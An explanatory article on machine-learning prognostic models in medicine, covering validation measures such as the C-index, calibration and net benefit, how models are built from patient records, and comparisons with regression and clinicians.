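# Machine-learning models for medical prognosis: how they are built, how they are validated, and how they compare with doctors

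## What a prognostic model predicts and how its accuracy is measured

A prognostic model uses what doctors know about a patient today to estimate the patient's future health, such as the chance of dying within 90 days or the time until a cancer returns. Doctors have used simple versions for years, such as the GRACE score, which estimates the risk of death after a heart attack from factors such as age, heart rate and blood pressure. Researchers now build many of these models with machine learning, in which an algorithm uses the records of earlier patients to set how much weight each piece of information gets. The forecasts help doctors and patients choose treatments and plan care near the end of life, and they help researchers sort volunteers in clinical trials by risk.

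Doctors also make such forecasts in their heads. Whether the models do it better depends on what counts as accurate. A model can put patients in roughly the right order of risk while estimating every patient's risk at a quarter of its true value, and some common measures of accuracy are unaffected by this error.

### Prognosis and diagnosis

*Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), the reporting standard known as TRIPOD, distinguishes diagnostic from prognostic models by time. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a disease is present now, while a prognostic model estimates the probability that an event will happen within a set period. The mathematics can be identical, and machine-learning researchers tend to call both "prediction". *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction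 models in mental health research* points out that many of the best-known medical AI systems, those that read scans, are diagnostic.

The distinction matters because scoring a model or a doctor requires a right answer to compare against, called the reference standard. For a prognosis, the reference standard is what later happens to the patient. Someone given a 30% chance of dying within a year is either alive or dead a year later, whatever the experts thought. Many diagnoses can't be checked this way. A pathologist grades a prostate biopsy by judging patterns under a microscope, and a colleague may grade the same slide differently. Researchers measure how well such judgements match with kappa, a statistic for agreement beyond chance. Studies of the same disease also often use different reference standards, some more accurate than others, according to *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction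 for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for people who review such research.

Prognosis has a milder form of the same problem. Death is a clear outcome, but the recorded date of a recurrence depends on when someone orders a scan and how a radiologist reads it. The same checklist cites a review of cancer models in which 40% of the studies defined their outcomes poorly. It was often unclear whether "mortality" meant death from the cancer or from any cause.

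### One group of patients, followed forward

Suppose a hospital wants forecasts for people with heart failure. Its cohort, the defined group it will follow, is everyone who goes home after a first admission for the condition. The starting point is the day of discharge, and a forecast may use only information available by that day. The event is death from any cause, and the time horizon is 12 months. Changing any of these changes what the model predicts. If the starting point were admission instead, the cohort would include people who die on the ward, and the 12-month risk would count those deaths.

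Hospitals lose track of some patients. If a patient moves abroad after six months, the hospital knows only that she survived at least that long, and statisticians call her record censored. Censoring can affect most of a cohort. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate survival models, mentions a 23-year prostate cancer study in which roughly 68–80% of the men did not die of the disease and so had censored records.

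How much harm this does depends on why patients leave. If the woman moved to be near her son, patients still under observation can reasonably represent her. If frailer patients move more often, but frailty is in the records, an analyst can compare her with equally frail patients who stayed. If she left because she felt her health declining, and nobody recorded that, the remaining patients will look healthier than the full group is. The analyst generally cannot tell from the data alone which of these is true, and so has to assume one and defend it.

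Excluding patients with incomplete follow-up does not solve the problem of missing outcomes. *Comparing Clinician Estimates versus a Statistical Tool for Predicting Risk of Death*, a study at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, counted every known death within 45 days of admission but excluded other patients whose last contact came before day 45. The exclusion is understandable because the forecasts for those patients could not be checked, but it removes only people last seen alive, which raises the apparent death rate.

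### Ranking patients: AUC and the C-index

Discrimination is how well forecasts rank patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event had a higher forecast risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

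The C-index, which Frank Harrell and colleagues proposed in 1982, extends the idea to survival times. It is calculated by comparing patients two at a time to see whether the one who died sooner had the higher forecast risk. Here are six of the heart failure patients, whom the hospital continued to follow past the 12-month horizon.

| Patient | Months followed | How follow-up ended | Forecast 12-month risk |
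|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Died | 80% |
| B | 5 | Died | 50% |
| C | 6 | Moved abroad, alive | 60% |
| D | 9 | Died | 70% |
| E | 14 | Died | 30% |
| F | 20 | Died | 40% |

Six patients make 15 pairs. A pair is comparable only if the shorter of the two follow-up times ended in death, because otherwise nobody knows who died first.

- A died first and can be compared with all five others. A also had the highest risk, so all 5 pairs are in the right order.
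- B died at five months, before C left, so B can be compared with C, D, E and F. B's 50% is above E and F but below C and D: 2 right out of 4.
- C left at six months. C might have died before or after D, E and F, so these 3 pairs drop out.
- D had a higher risk than both E and F: 2 out of 2.
- E died before F but had the lower risk: 0 out of 1.

The model ordered 9 of the 12 comparable pairs correctly, so its C-index is 0.75. If the hospital had traced patient C, all 15 pairs would have been comparable, and the C-index would have been between 0.67 (if C outlived everyone) and 0.80 (if C died between D and E).

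The AUC at 12 months is different for the same people. A, B and D had died by then, E and F were alive, and C's status is unknown. In all six pairs of one dead and one living patient, the dead patient had the higher forecast, so the AUC is a perfect 1.0. It ignores the order of deaths within the year and after it. Both figures are correct. A hospital deciding whom to see this year may care only about the AUC, but someone advising patients on how long they have also needs a measure that takes the order of deaths into account.

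Published C-indices also depend on the software used to compute them. *The C-index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2025) compared software packages and found that seemingly equal implementations can give different values. Some packages give half credit when two patients have the same forecast, while others give none. One reports the larger of C and 1 − C, so a model that ranks patients backwards can look good. Some apply a correction for censoring that Hajime Uno and colleagues published in 2011. It gives extra weight to deaths observed despite a high chance of censoring by that time, to make up for censored patients. The weights are valid only if the assumption about censoring holds, and a few very late deaths can dominate the result unless the analyst sets a cut-off time.

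Using a different version of the index can reverse a comparison between models. Sierra and colleagues tested five models on 1,937 breast cancer patients. DeepHit, a neural network, ranked first on a version that compares two patients' predicted survival at the moment one of them dies, but at the bottom on the versions that first reduce each patient to a single risk score. This is probably because DeepHit's training rewards the kind of ranking that the first version measures.

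### Good ranking, wrong risks

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the event. Ranking measures such as the C-index don't measure calibration. Lillelund and colleagues note that a model's C-index would still be high if it predicted that every patient would live exactly twice as long as they did.

Suppose the hospital traced 1,000 of the heart failure patients for the full 12 months. Two models sort these patients into the same three groups, but the predicted risks differ between the models.

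| Group | Patients | Deaths within 12 months | Risk from model X | Risk from model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 20 | 4% | 1% |
| Middle | 300 | 60 | 20% | 5% |
| High | 200 | 120 | 60% | 15% |

Both models rank the patients in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.825 when ties get half credit. Software set to give ties no credit would return 0.72. Model X is perfectly calibrated, since its predictions of 4%, 20% and 60% match the death rates in its groups. Model Y predicts 50 deaths, but 200 occurred. A doctor relying on model Y would tell a patient in the high-risk group that the risk is 15% when it is actually 60%.

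Calibration alone is not enough either. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 20% would match the overall death rate exactly but have an AUC of 0.5.

Real models can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two British models of 10-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had 0.771, so Framingham looks slightly better on AUC alone. But Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

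Statisticians check calibration at several levels of strictness. The ratio of observed to expected events shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall (for model Y it is 200/50, or 4). The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks are spread too widely. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a model has learned chance patterns in its development data. A calibration plot compares predicted with observed risk over the whole range, and can reveal that a model's predictions are too high in one part and too low in another. No model can be perfectly calibrated for every combination of patient characteristics. A "20% risk" describes a group of people with similar predictions, and their actual risks may differ.

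### From a risk to a decision

Doctors must eventually decide whether to act on a patient's forecast risk. Suppose the hospital offers a long home visit from a palliative care team to every patient whose forecast risk is at least 10%. Model X flags the 500 patients in the middle and high groups. Of these, 180 die within the year (true positives) and 320 survive (false positives). The model misses 20 patients who die and correctly leaves 480 survivors unflagged.

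Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag, here 480 of 800, or 60%. Both are calculated by grouping patients by outcome, which nobody knows on the day of discharge. A doctor looking at a flagged patient wants to know what share of flagged patients go on to die, which is the positive predictive value (PPV), here 180 of 500, or 36%.

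PPV depends heavily on how common the event is. *Performance, Recalibration, and Implementation of In-Hospital Mortality Prediction Models for Myocardial Infarction* (Xing, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 4.4% of heart attack patients in a Chinese registry died in hospital, compared with 27.33% of those in cardiogenic shock, when the heart cannot pump enough blood. Suppose a model had 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity in both groups. Among 1,000 heart attack patients, it would flag about 40 who die and 382 who survive, a PPV of 9%. Among 1,000 patients in shock, it would flag about 246 who die and 291 who survive, a PPV of 46%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would probably differ between the groups too. A PPV measured at one hospital is therefore a poor guide to the PPV at another with sicker or healthier patients.

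None of these figures takes account of how bad each kind of mistake is. Net benefit does. With n patients, TP true positives, FP false positives and an action threshold t, it is

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

The last term is the odds at the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it as an exchange rate. A doctor who acts at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so each false positive subtracts one-ninth of what a true positive adds. For model X, the net benefit is 180/1,000 − 320/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.180 − 0.036 = 0.144. This is equivalent to finding 14.4 dying patients in every 100 patients with no unnecessary visits. The figure means little until it is compared with the alternatives, including visiting everyone and visiting no one.

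| Policy at a 10% threshold | True positives | False positives | PPV | Correctly classified | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 180 | 320 | 36% | 66% | 0.144 |
| Model Y | 120 | 80 | 60% | 84% | 0.111 |
| Visit everyone | 200 | 800 | 20% | 20% | 0.111 |
| Visit no one | 0 | 0 | – | 80% | 0 |

Model Y predicts risks so low that only the high group reaches 10%. It has a higher PPV and a larger share of correct classifications than model X, but its net benefit is no better than that of visiting everyone without a model. The share of correct classifications is nearly useless here because visiting no one would classify 80% of patients correctly. Compared with visiting everyone, using model X is equivalent to avoiding 30 unnecessary visits per 100 patients, after accounting for the deaths it misses.

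The choice of threshold is a value judgement, and doctors disagree about it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a diagnostic model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable threshold for advanced surgery anywhere from 5% to 40%. Analysts therefore draw a decision curve, which plots net benefit across the range of plausible thresholds. In the heart failure example, a doctor who would act at a 3% risk gains nothing from model X, because its lowest forecast is 4% and every patient would get a visit anyway.

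ADNEX also shows that a high AUC is not enough to judge a model. In a test on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. At the 10% threshold, it produced 414 true positives and 164 false positives, a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for all the women would have had a net benefit of about 0.43. The difference amounts to roughly 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, a worthwhile improvement that few readers would guess from either net benefit figure.

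### Which measures to report

The published version of that guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), reviews 32 measures for yes-or-no outcomes and recommends four items as essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot showing the forecast risks separately for patients with and without the event. It also checks whether each measure is "proper", meaning that on average no set of wrong probabilities can score better than the true ones. The share of correct classifications fails this test at most clinically relevant thresholds, as model Y's 84% against model X's 66% illustrates. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's risks to fit the new patients, most of the summary classification scores got worse.

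Only a quarter of the studies in *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* evaluated calibration. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival-analysis papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit the paper's stated aim, often without stating any assumption about censoring. A claim that a model outperforms doctors may therefore be based only on how well it ranks patients by risk.

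Good scores on all these measures do not establish that using a model helps patients. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep strong discrimination or calibration after hospitals adopt it and still harm patients by making what they call self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have worked, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct.

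## How a model is built from patient records

Developers of a prognostic model start with the records of past patients. They choose a question, convert each record to a row of numbers, and use an algorithm to search for the rule that best links those numbers to what happened next. On ordinary hospital data, the choice of question and the way records are converted often matter more than the algorithm, though the algorithm gets most of the attention.

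City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, has a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying within 90 days. In *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model*, Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues (2022) compare the model's forecasts with those of the centre's oncologists and give enough detail to follow how they built it.

### Choosing the question and the patients

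City of Hope wanted a model that would prompt conversations about the benefits and burdens of further treatment. Its oncologists, who see many patients with advanced cancer, thought a prediction of survival over the next three months would be useful for this. Developers can build such a model only from the records of patients known to have been alive or dead 90 days later.

Zachariah and colleagues used records from January 2013 to April 2019 for 28,484 patients, some living and some dead. They picked one prediction date for each patient, and the model used only what was in the record by that date to predict death within the following 90 days. Using one date per patient keeps people who visit the hospital every week from counting more than people who come twice a year.

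Patients needed at least two encounters with the hospital, to provide a minimum of data. Living patients also needed a completed visit at least a year after the chosen date. News of a death elsewhere can take up to six months to reach the hospital, so without this rule some dead patients would have been recorded as survivors. However, like the exclusion at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the rule raises the apparent death rate.

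### Keeping the future out of the data

Data leakage occurs when developers give a model information that nobody would have when making a real forecast. It is a particular danger in the last days of life, when a record may fill with signs that staff already expect the death, such as a switch to comfort care. A model trained on those days could score well by recognising patients who are visibly dying, which is too late to help anyone plan. To reduce this risk, Zachariah and colleagues picked no dates within 7 days of a death. They also limited the number within 30 days so that near-term deaths would not dominate the training data.

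This filter requires knowing when patients died, so nobody can use it to remove those with less than a week to live once the model runs in a clinic. The clinic's patients therefore differ somewhat from those in the training data. The sampling also changes the share of patients who die, so a score of 0.3 may not mean a 30% risk. The model needs a calibration check on an unfiltered group of patients.

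A seemingly harmless predictor can also be unavailable when the forecast is needed. In *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool*, Kwok, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model for infants born at 23 to 27 weeks of pregnancy, partly to help parents and doctors decide on care around the birth. One of its two most important predictors is birth weight relative to gestation. Before the birth, doctors can only estimate the baby's weight. The estimate can be quite different from the actual weight, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the forecasts inaccurate.

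Readers can spot such problems only if developers say when the forecast takes place. Developers can use a pathologist's findings from a removed tumour in a model for choosing treatment after the operation, but not in one for deciding whether to operate. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* covered 196 studies, more than 70% of which did not say when the forecast takes place.

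### Turning a record into predictors

A medical record is a list of dated entries that differs from patient to patient, but most algorithms need the same columns for everyone. City of Hope's model uses 493 columns, or features, drawn from demographic details, diagnoses, laboratory tests and flowsheets (the charts on which staff log repeated readings). For the tests and flowsheets, the developers summarised the entries from the 180 days before the prediction date.

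Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019) describe a similar model, built at the University of Pennsylvania, in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*. For each of the 100 most common laboratory tests, they recorded the first, last, lowest and highest values, the spread, the number of results, and the share that doctors had ordered urgently. A patient's albumin, a blood protein that often falls in serious illness, might be 4.0, then 3.6, then 3.1 grams per decilitre. The model's inputs would include a first value of 4.0, a last value of 3.1 and a count of three, and it could detect the decline from these.

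The number of tests and the share of urgent ones depend on doctors' behaviour as well as on the patient's condition. A worried doctor orders more tests and wants them sooner. The predictions of a model with these features are therefore based partly on doctors' judgement, and if the model later outperforms doctors, that judgement is part of the reason.

Diagnoses need more work because there are thousands of codes. Parikh and colleagues grouped the codes into 31 conditions and counted how often each appeared over the whole record and in the last 180 days. City of Hope used embeddings, a technique from language processing that assigns each code a list of numbers and gives similar numbers to codes that occur in similar contexts. Embeddings keep more detail than grouping does, but a doctor can't read the resulting columns as medical facts.

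Other developers use far fewer predictors. Kwok and colleagues chose nine in advance, based on earlier research and national guidance, including gestational age, sex and whether the mother had received steroids before the birth. In *A Prediction Model for Risk of Death in Kidney Transplant Recipients*, Debiais-Deschamps, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) narrowed 121 candidates to 14. They tested how each candidate alone was related to survival, analysed 46 of them together, and then removed the weaker ones step by step, with advice from clinical experts.

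This kind of selection can let in predictors by chance. With 121 candidates and the kidney researchers' entry threshold of a P value below 0.10, about 12 would pass even if none were related to survival. Two other selection methods gave the researchers a consistent set of predictors, which is reassuring. The general safeguard is to choose predictors using only the training patients, because the final test will make the model look better than it is if the test patients helped to choose the predictors.

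### Dealing with missing values

When patient records have missing values, developers can fill them in, drop those patients, or use a method that works despite them. City of Hope mostly relied on such a method, decision trees, in which the software can send patients with a missing value down a default path at each branch. Parikh and colleagues filled in missing values with the median, or with zero for counts. Debiais-Deschamps and colleagues, who were missing 8.5% of their data, used a machine-learning method to estimate the missing values from the rest of each patient's record.

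Kwok and colleagues excluded infants with incomplete data, which reduced their test group from 6,496 to 5,879. Almost all of these infants were excluded because their records did not show whether the mother had received steroids. Excluding patients can bias the results unless the remaining patients are similar to those excluded.

A missing value can be informative, since a doctor may skip a test because the patient seems well. El Emam (2026), in *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, notes that a missing hormone receptor result might reflect a clerical error or a tumour sample that the pathologist found ambiguous. Filling the gap with an average hides this information. The model can instead use the fact that a value is missing, but its forecasts then depend on one hospital's habits in ordering and recording tests.

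Filling gaps can also leak information if developers calculate the average from all patients, including those set aside for testing. In *Prognostic Value of Systemic Inflammation Markers and Clinical Factors*, a study of an aggressive brain cancer, the researchers avoided this by recalculating the filling values from the training group alone each time they divided their patients into training and test groups.

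### From predictors to a risk

Logistic regression is the simplest common method for a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each predictor x by a weight b, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The score is the logarithm of the odds, so each weight is the change in the log odds when a predictor rises by one unit. Kwok and colleagues give the example of a boy born at 24 weeks weighing 600 grams, whose mother received no steroids and gave birth in a hospital without a neonatal intensive care unit. His forecast risk of death is 70%, which corresponds to a score of 0.85. With a full course of steroids and birth in a hospital with such a unit, the risk is 45%, a score of −0.20. Together, those two changes lower the score by 1.05. If the model has no interaction terms, the same shift would lower another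 infant's risk from 20% to about 8%. The weights describe differences between groups of infants in the records, and steroids or the unit may not have caused the whole difference.

With hundreds of predictors, ordinary regression gives weight to chance patterns. Penalised regression discourages this by adding a cost for large weights. The algorithm minimises

misfit to the data + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|)

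where λ sets how heavy the penalty is. This version, called the lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero and so also selects predictors. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, which shrinks them all but removes none.

Cox regression is the standard method when the time of death matters and some records are censored. It models the hazard, the rate at which patients who are still alive at time t die:

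h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the same for everyone and can rise and fall over time. The exponential, r, raises or lowers it for a particular patient. At each death, the fitting procedure compares the patient who died with everyone still under observation. If a patient moves abroad after six months, her record is still used in every comparison up to then.

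To turn the hazard into a risk by time t, one needs S₀(t), the share of baseline patients still alive at that time:

risk by time t = 1 − S₀(t)^r

In the kidney model, each extra year of age multiplies the hazard by 1.07, so ten years multiply it by about 1.97. If a baseline patient has a 10% risk of dying within ten years, an otherwise identical patient ten years older has a risk of 1 − 0.90^1.97, or about 19%. The basic Cox model assumes that such ratios stay constant over time and that each extra year of age multiplies the hazard by the same amount. Analysts can relax both assumptions by adding terms that let an effect change over time or follow a curve, but they have to specify these terms themselves.

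Decision trees can fit curves and thresholds without this help. A tree divides patients by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether albumin is below 3.5 and then whether weight has fallen. In gradient boosting, the method City of Hope used, the algorithm adds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the error that remains. Suppose every patient starts with a 15% risk, a score of −1.73. If patients with low albumin died more often than that, the first tree might add 0.2 to their scores, raising their risk to 18%. A random forest also combines many trees, but it grows them independently on random samples of the data and averages their forecasts.

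City of Hope's final model has 357 trees with a maximum depth of 6. Each patient passes through at most six conditions per tree, and a tree can sort patients into up to 64 groups, each with its own adjustment to the prediction. The model could therefore hold up to 22,848 adjustments, nearly as many as there were patients in the data. This flexibility lets boosted trees fit complicated patterns, but it also makes overfitting easy.

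For images, developers usually choose a convolutional neural network. A digital image is a grid of numbers, and the network passes small grids of weights, called filters, across it. A filter gives a high value wherever a certain local pattern, such as an edge, appears. Later layers combine these values to detect larger patterns, and the last layer typically computes a score from the results with a weighted sum like the one in logistic or Cox regression. Training adjusts all the weights together, so developers don't have to specify which patterns matter.

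### Tuning the model and fixing its final form

The algorithm calculates the weights or trees, but developers have to choose settings such as the penalty λ, the number of trees and their depth, commonly by cross-validation. In the five-part version, which Parikh and colleagues used, developers split the training patients into five groups, fit the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group. They then keep the settings with the best average result.

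Tuning reduces overfitting but does not always eliminate it. Parikh and colleagues' random forest had an AUC of 0.98 on its training patients and 0.88 on patients set aside for testing. The AUC of their boosted trees fell from 0.94 to 0.87.

Developers also choose what to tune for. El Emam tuned for calibration because doctors and patients would act on the probabilities themselves. Only 2.5% of the women in the training cohort died of breast cancer within five years. A common remedy for such rare events is to artificially increase the share of deaths during training. El Emam tried this and found that calibration became much worse. A model trained on an inflated death rate tends to predict too many deaths.

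City of Hope's developers trained their model on earlier patients and tested it on later ones, as a hospital would have to do in practice. After this test they retrained the model with the test patients included. This is reasonable because more data usually helps, but it means the version they deployed was not quite the one they had tested.

From October 2019, the final model produced daily batches of forecasts that doctors could not see. New laboratory results triggered each forecast. During this period, most patients at City of Hope's community clinics got no usable forecast, because the clinics seldom ordered the tests the model needed from the main centre's laboratory. The model's AUC across all patients also fell in late spring 2020, when the pandemic changed who came to the hospital, and recovered that summer.

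### What clinicians contribute

Before any algorithm runs, clinicians decide which outcome is worth predicting and which predictors make medical sense, as in the kidney and preterm studies. They may also set the risk at which the model flags a patient. Parikh and colleagues chose a threshold of 30%, partly by agreement among the clinicians on their team.

The training cases also have to be labelled, and how much work that takes depends on the outcome. Labelling deaths takes little expert judgement, although the records can be incomplete. Parikh and colleagues combined hospital records with a US government death file that is known to omit some deaths. If the outcome is what a scan or a tissue sample shows, experts have to label each case, and their disagreements and mistakes carry over into the model. Predictors may need expert work too. For the kidney model, researchers collected each patient's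 medical history by hand, and senior nephrologists reviewed it.

Clinicians can also review a finished model's output. In October 2018, Parikh and colleagues gave 15 clinicians at a community cancer practice weekly lists of patients the model had flagged. The clinicians assessed 171 of 328 flagged appointments and judged 100 patients suitable for a conversation about goals and end-of-life wishes.

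This shows that many clinicians found the lists usable, but as Parikh and colleagues say, it does not validate the forecasts. A patient may be suitable for the conversation and live for years, or may be close to death but unsuitable that week because of known family wishes. The clinicians saw only flagged patients, so their answers can't be used to assess patients the model missed, and seeing the flag may have made them more likely to say yes. Their approval also had little to do with the predicted risk, which averaged 67% for patients they considered suitable and 64% for the others.

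If a forecast counts as right when doctors agree with it, no model can be rated more accurate than doctors. Validation therefore requires waiting to see which patients die, both among those the model flagged and among those it didn't.

### Do flexible methods beat regression?

Trees and neural networks can represent patterns that a plain regression misses. They improve forecasts only if those patterns are strong enough in the data. Four of the studies above fitted regression and more flexible methods to patients from the same source, with these results for ranking (AUC or C-index):

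| Study and outcome | Patients compared | Regression | Best flexible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues: death within 180 days, cancer | 7,958 | 0.86 | 0.88 (random forest) |
| Kwok and colleagues: death before discharge, extremely preterm infants | 5,879 | 0.746 | 0.757 (three methods tied) |
| Debiais-Deschamps and colleagues: death within 10 years, kidney transplant | 1,566 | 0.80 | 0.78 (boosted trees) |
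| El Emam: death from breast cancer within 5 years | about 1,140 | 0.799 | 0.802 (boosted trees) |

The differences are small and do not all favor the same method. In the preterm study, a gap of 0.011 means the best methods correctly ordered about 11 more of every 1,000 pairs made up of an infant who died and one who survived. Logistic regression had a nearly perfect calibration slope of 1.01, compared with 1.26 for the random forest, whose forecasts were too bunched together. Kwok and colleagues chose logistic regression because doctors know it and can interpret it. They think the methods gave similar results because all nine predictors describe the period around birth, while much of what decides an infant's survival happens later and so was not available to any of the methods.

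Parikh and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC between the random forest and logistic regression, but they point to the forest's higher positive predictive value. Each model flagged the 2% of patients it rated at highest risk, about 159 people. Of those flagged by the forest, 51.3% died (roughly 82 patients), compared with 44.7% (roughly 71) for logistic regression. The uncertainty range for the forest's figure, 43.6% to 58.8%, includes 44.7%.

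The kidney result may slightly overstate how well Cox regression performs, because the researchers had chosen its 14 predictors using the same patients. Even so, none of the six machine-learning models they tried did better.

The breast cancer models are harder to compare because their headline figures do not cover the same women. El Emam used data from a trial of 7,563 women to re-estimate the 26 parameters of PREDICT v3, an existing tool based on Cox regression. Refitting raised the AUC from 0.738 to 0.799 and cut the average calibration error from 4.2 percentage points to 0.5. The random forest had a lower AUC, 0.744, but the smallest calibration error, 0.3 points. PREDICT needs certain inputs and produced no forecast for about a quarter of the test group, while the tree-based methods produced one for everybody.

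Among the women whom all the models could assess, boosted trees ranked patients as well as the refitted regression but had a calibration error of 4.3 points. The forest's calibration advantage disappeared in this group (0.6 points against 0.5), but it could still make fairly well-calibrated forecasts for women with missing information, which is a practical benefit. Each test group contained only about 37 deaths, too few to show whether small differences between the models were real. In another trial, whose patients had more advanced cancers, the refitted regression and all the new models were less well calibrated than the original PREDICT.

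Reviews of the wider literature disagree on whether machine learning predicts survival better than Cox regression. In *Application of machine learning in predicting survival outcomes involving real-world data*, 15 of the 17 studies that included a Cox model reported that machine learning did better. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* also found an advantage in almost all cancer types. Huang, Bazzazzadehgan and colleagues (2025) pooled seven cancer studies in *Comparison of machine learning methods versus traditional Cox regression for survival prediction* and found no advantage. They estimated a difference in AUC or C-index of 0.01, with an uncertainty range from −0.01 to 0.03. Seven is a small number of studies, and the range does not rule out a small gain.

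A simple count of wins can mislead. Researchers who propose a new method have an incentive to put more effort into it than into its rival. Of the 196 studies in the systematic review, 22 never split or resampled their data and 11 reported results only for the training patients. Measured on its training patients, Parikh and colleagues' forest would have scored 0.98. Regression is also often put at a disadvantage. *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies* covers ten articles that tested methods on artificial data. Several used data with curved effects or effects that changed over time, but none of those articles gave the Cox model the terms it needed to represent such effects.

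In *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data* (2024), Burk, Zobolas and colleagues tried to remove these biases. They compared 19 models on 34 real datasets, gave each method a tuning budget in proportion to its number of settings, and invited the software's maintainers to comment on the set-up. Some forests and boosting methods ranked higher on average than Cox regression, but none was significantly better. The study covered only datasets with more patients than predictors, and it left out deep neural networks because the available software was too unstable.

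Which model performs better also depends on the measure used. Graf and Todd (2025), in *Comparison of the Cox proportional hazards model and Random Survival Forest algorithm*, used clinical trial data and simulations. Random forests usually had the better C-index, while Cox forecasts were sometimes better calibrated. Cox regression often did better overall when its assumption of constant hazard ratios was false, although one would expect a forest to do better in that situation. *Beyond Cox Models* (2025), which includes three artificial datasets designed to violate Cox's assumptions, concludes that the best method depends on the type of data.

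Regression is a strong default for a few dozen well-measured predictors, and a more complicated model should have to outperform a carefully fitted regression. The choice is less clear for the City of Hope data, which have 493 features and many missing values. In their main results, Zachariah and colleagues compare the boosted trees with oncologists, not with a regression on the same data, so those results don't show how much the trees improve on regression.

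### When images and free text change the answer

Regression can use an image once someone has measured a feature in it. The kidney model, for example, includes the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber, which is entered into the Cox formula as a single number. Applying regression to the raw pixels would be useless, because it would give each pixel a fixed weight, and the same tumour may appear in the top left of one scan and the centre of another. A neural network can find a pattern wherever it appears, including patterns that radiologists do not routinely measure.

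In these cases a flexible method can use information that was unavailable to regression models. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* found that deep learning and related methods seemed to perform best, though only a minority of papers reported such results. Only 23 of its 196 studies used raw images, while 70 used genetic or other molecular data. In molecular data, predictors can outnumber patients, and an unpenalised Cox model then cannot be fitted reliably.

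Researchers often compare a neural network that uses scans with a Cox model that uses only age and cancer stage. If the network predicts better, the cause could be the scans, the algorithm or both. A fairer test first adds the radiologist's measurements to the Cox model, then adds the network's score as another predictor and checks whether forecasts improve for new patients.

Doctors' notes can describe things that coded fields leave out, such as how easily a patient walked into the room, and a language model can convert them into numbers for a forecast. But notes also contain doctors' own expectations. If an oncologist writes that she has discussed hospice with the family, a model that relies on that sentence is partly repeating her prognosis. This is not leakage, because the sentence was available on the day of the forecast.

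## How many patients are enough

Each test group for the breast cancer models contained more than a thousand women but only about 37 deaths. To learn or check which features are associated with death, researchers have to compare patients who died with patients who survived. Adding another thousand survivors would improve that comparison very little, because it would still include only about 37 deaths.

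### Events, patients and bias

Statisticians therefore judge a cohort by its effective sample size. For a yes-or-no outcome, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* defines this as the number of patients with the event or the number without it, whichever is smaller. For survival times, it is the number who have the event by the time of interest. A prostate cancer cohort in Graz, Austria, had 1,517 patients but only 53 deaths from the disease.

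When most patients have the event, the number without it limits how many predictors a model can support. *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* included 108 patients, 71 with the event and 37 without. Two of its models had 21 candidate predictors, which left fewer than two patients without the event per predictor. The researchers estimated that they needed about 1,226 patients and called their results exploratory.

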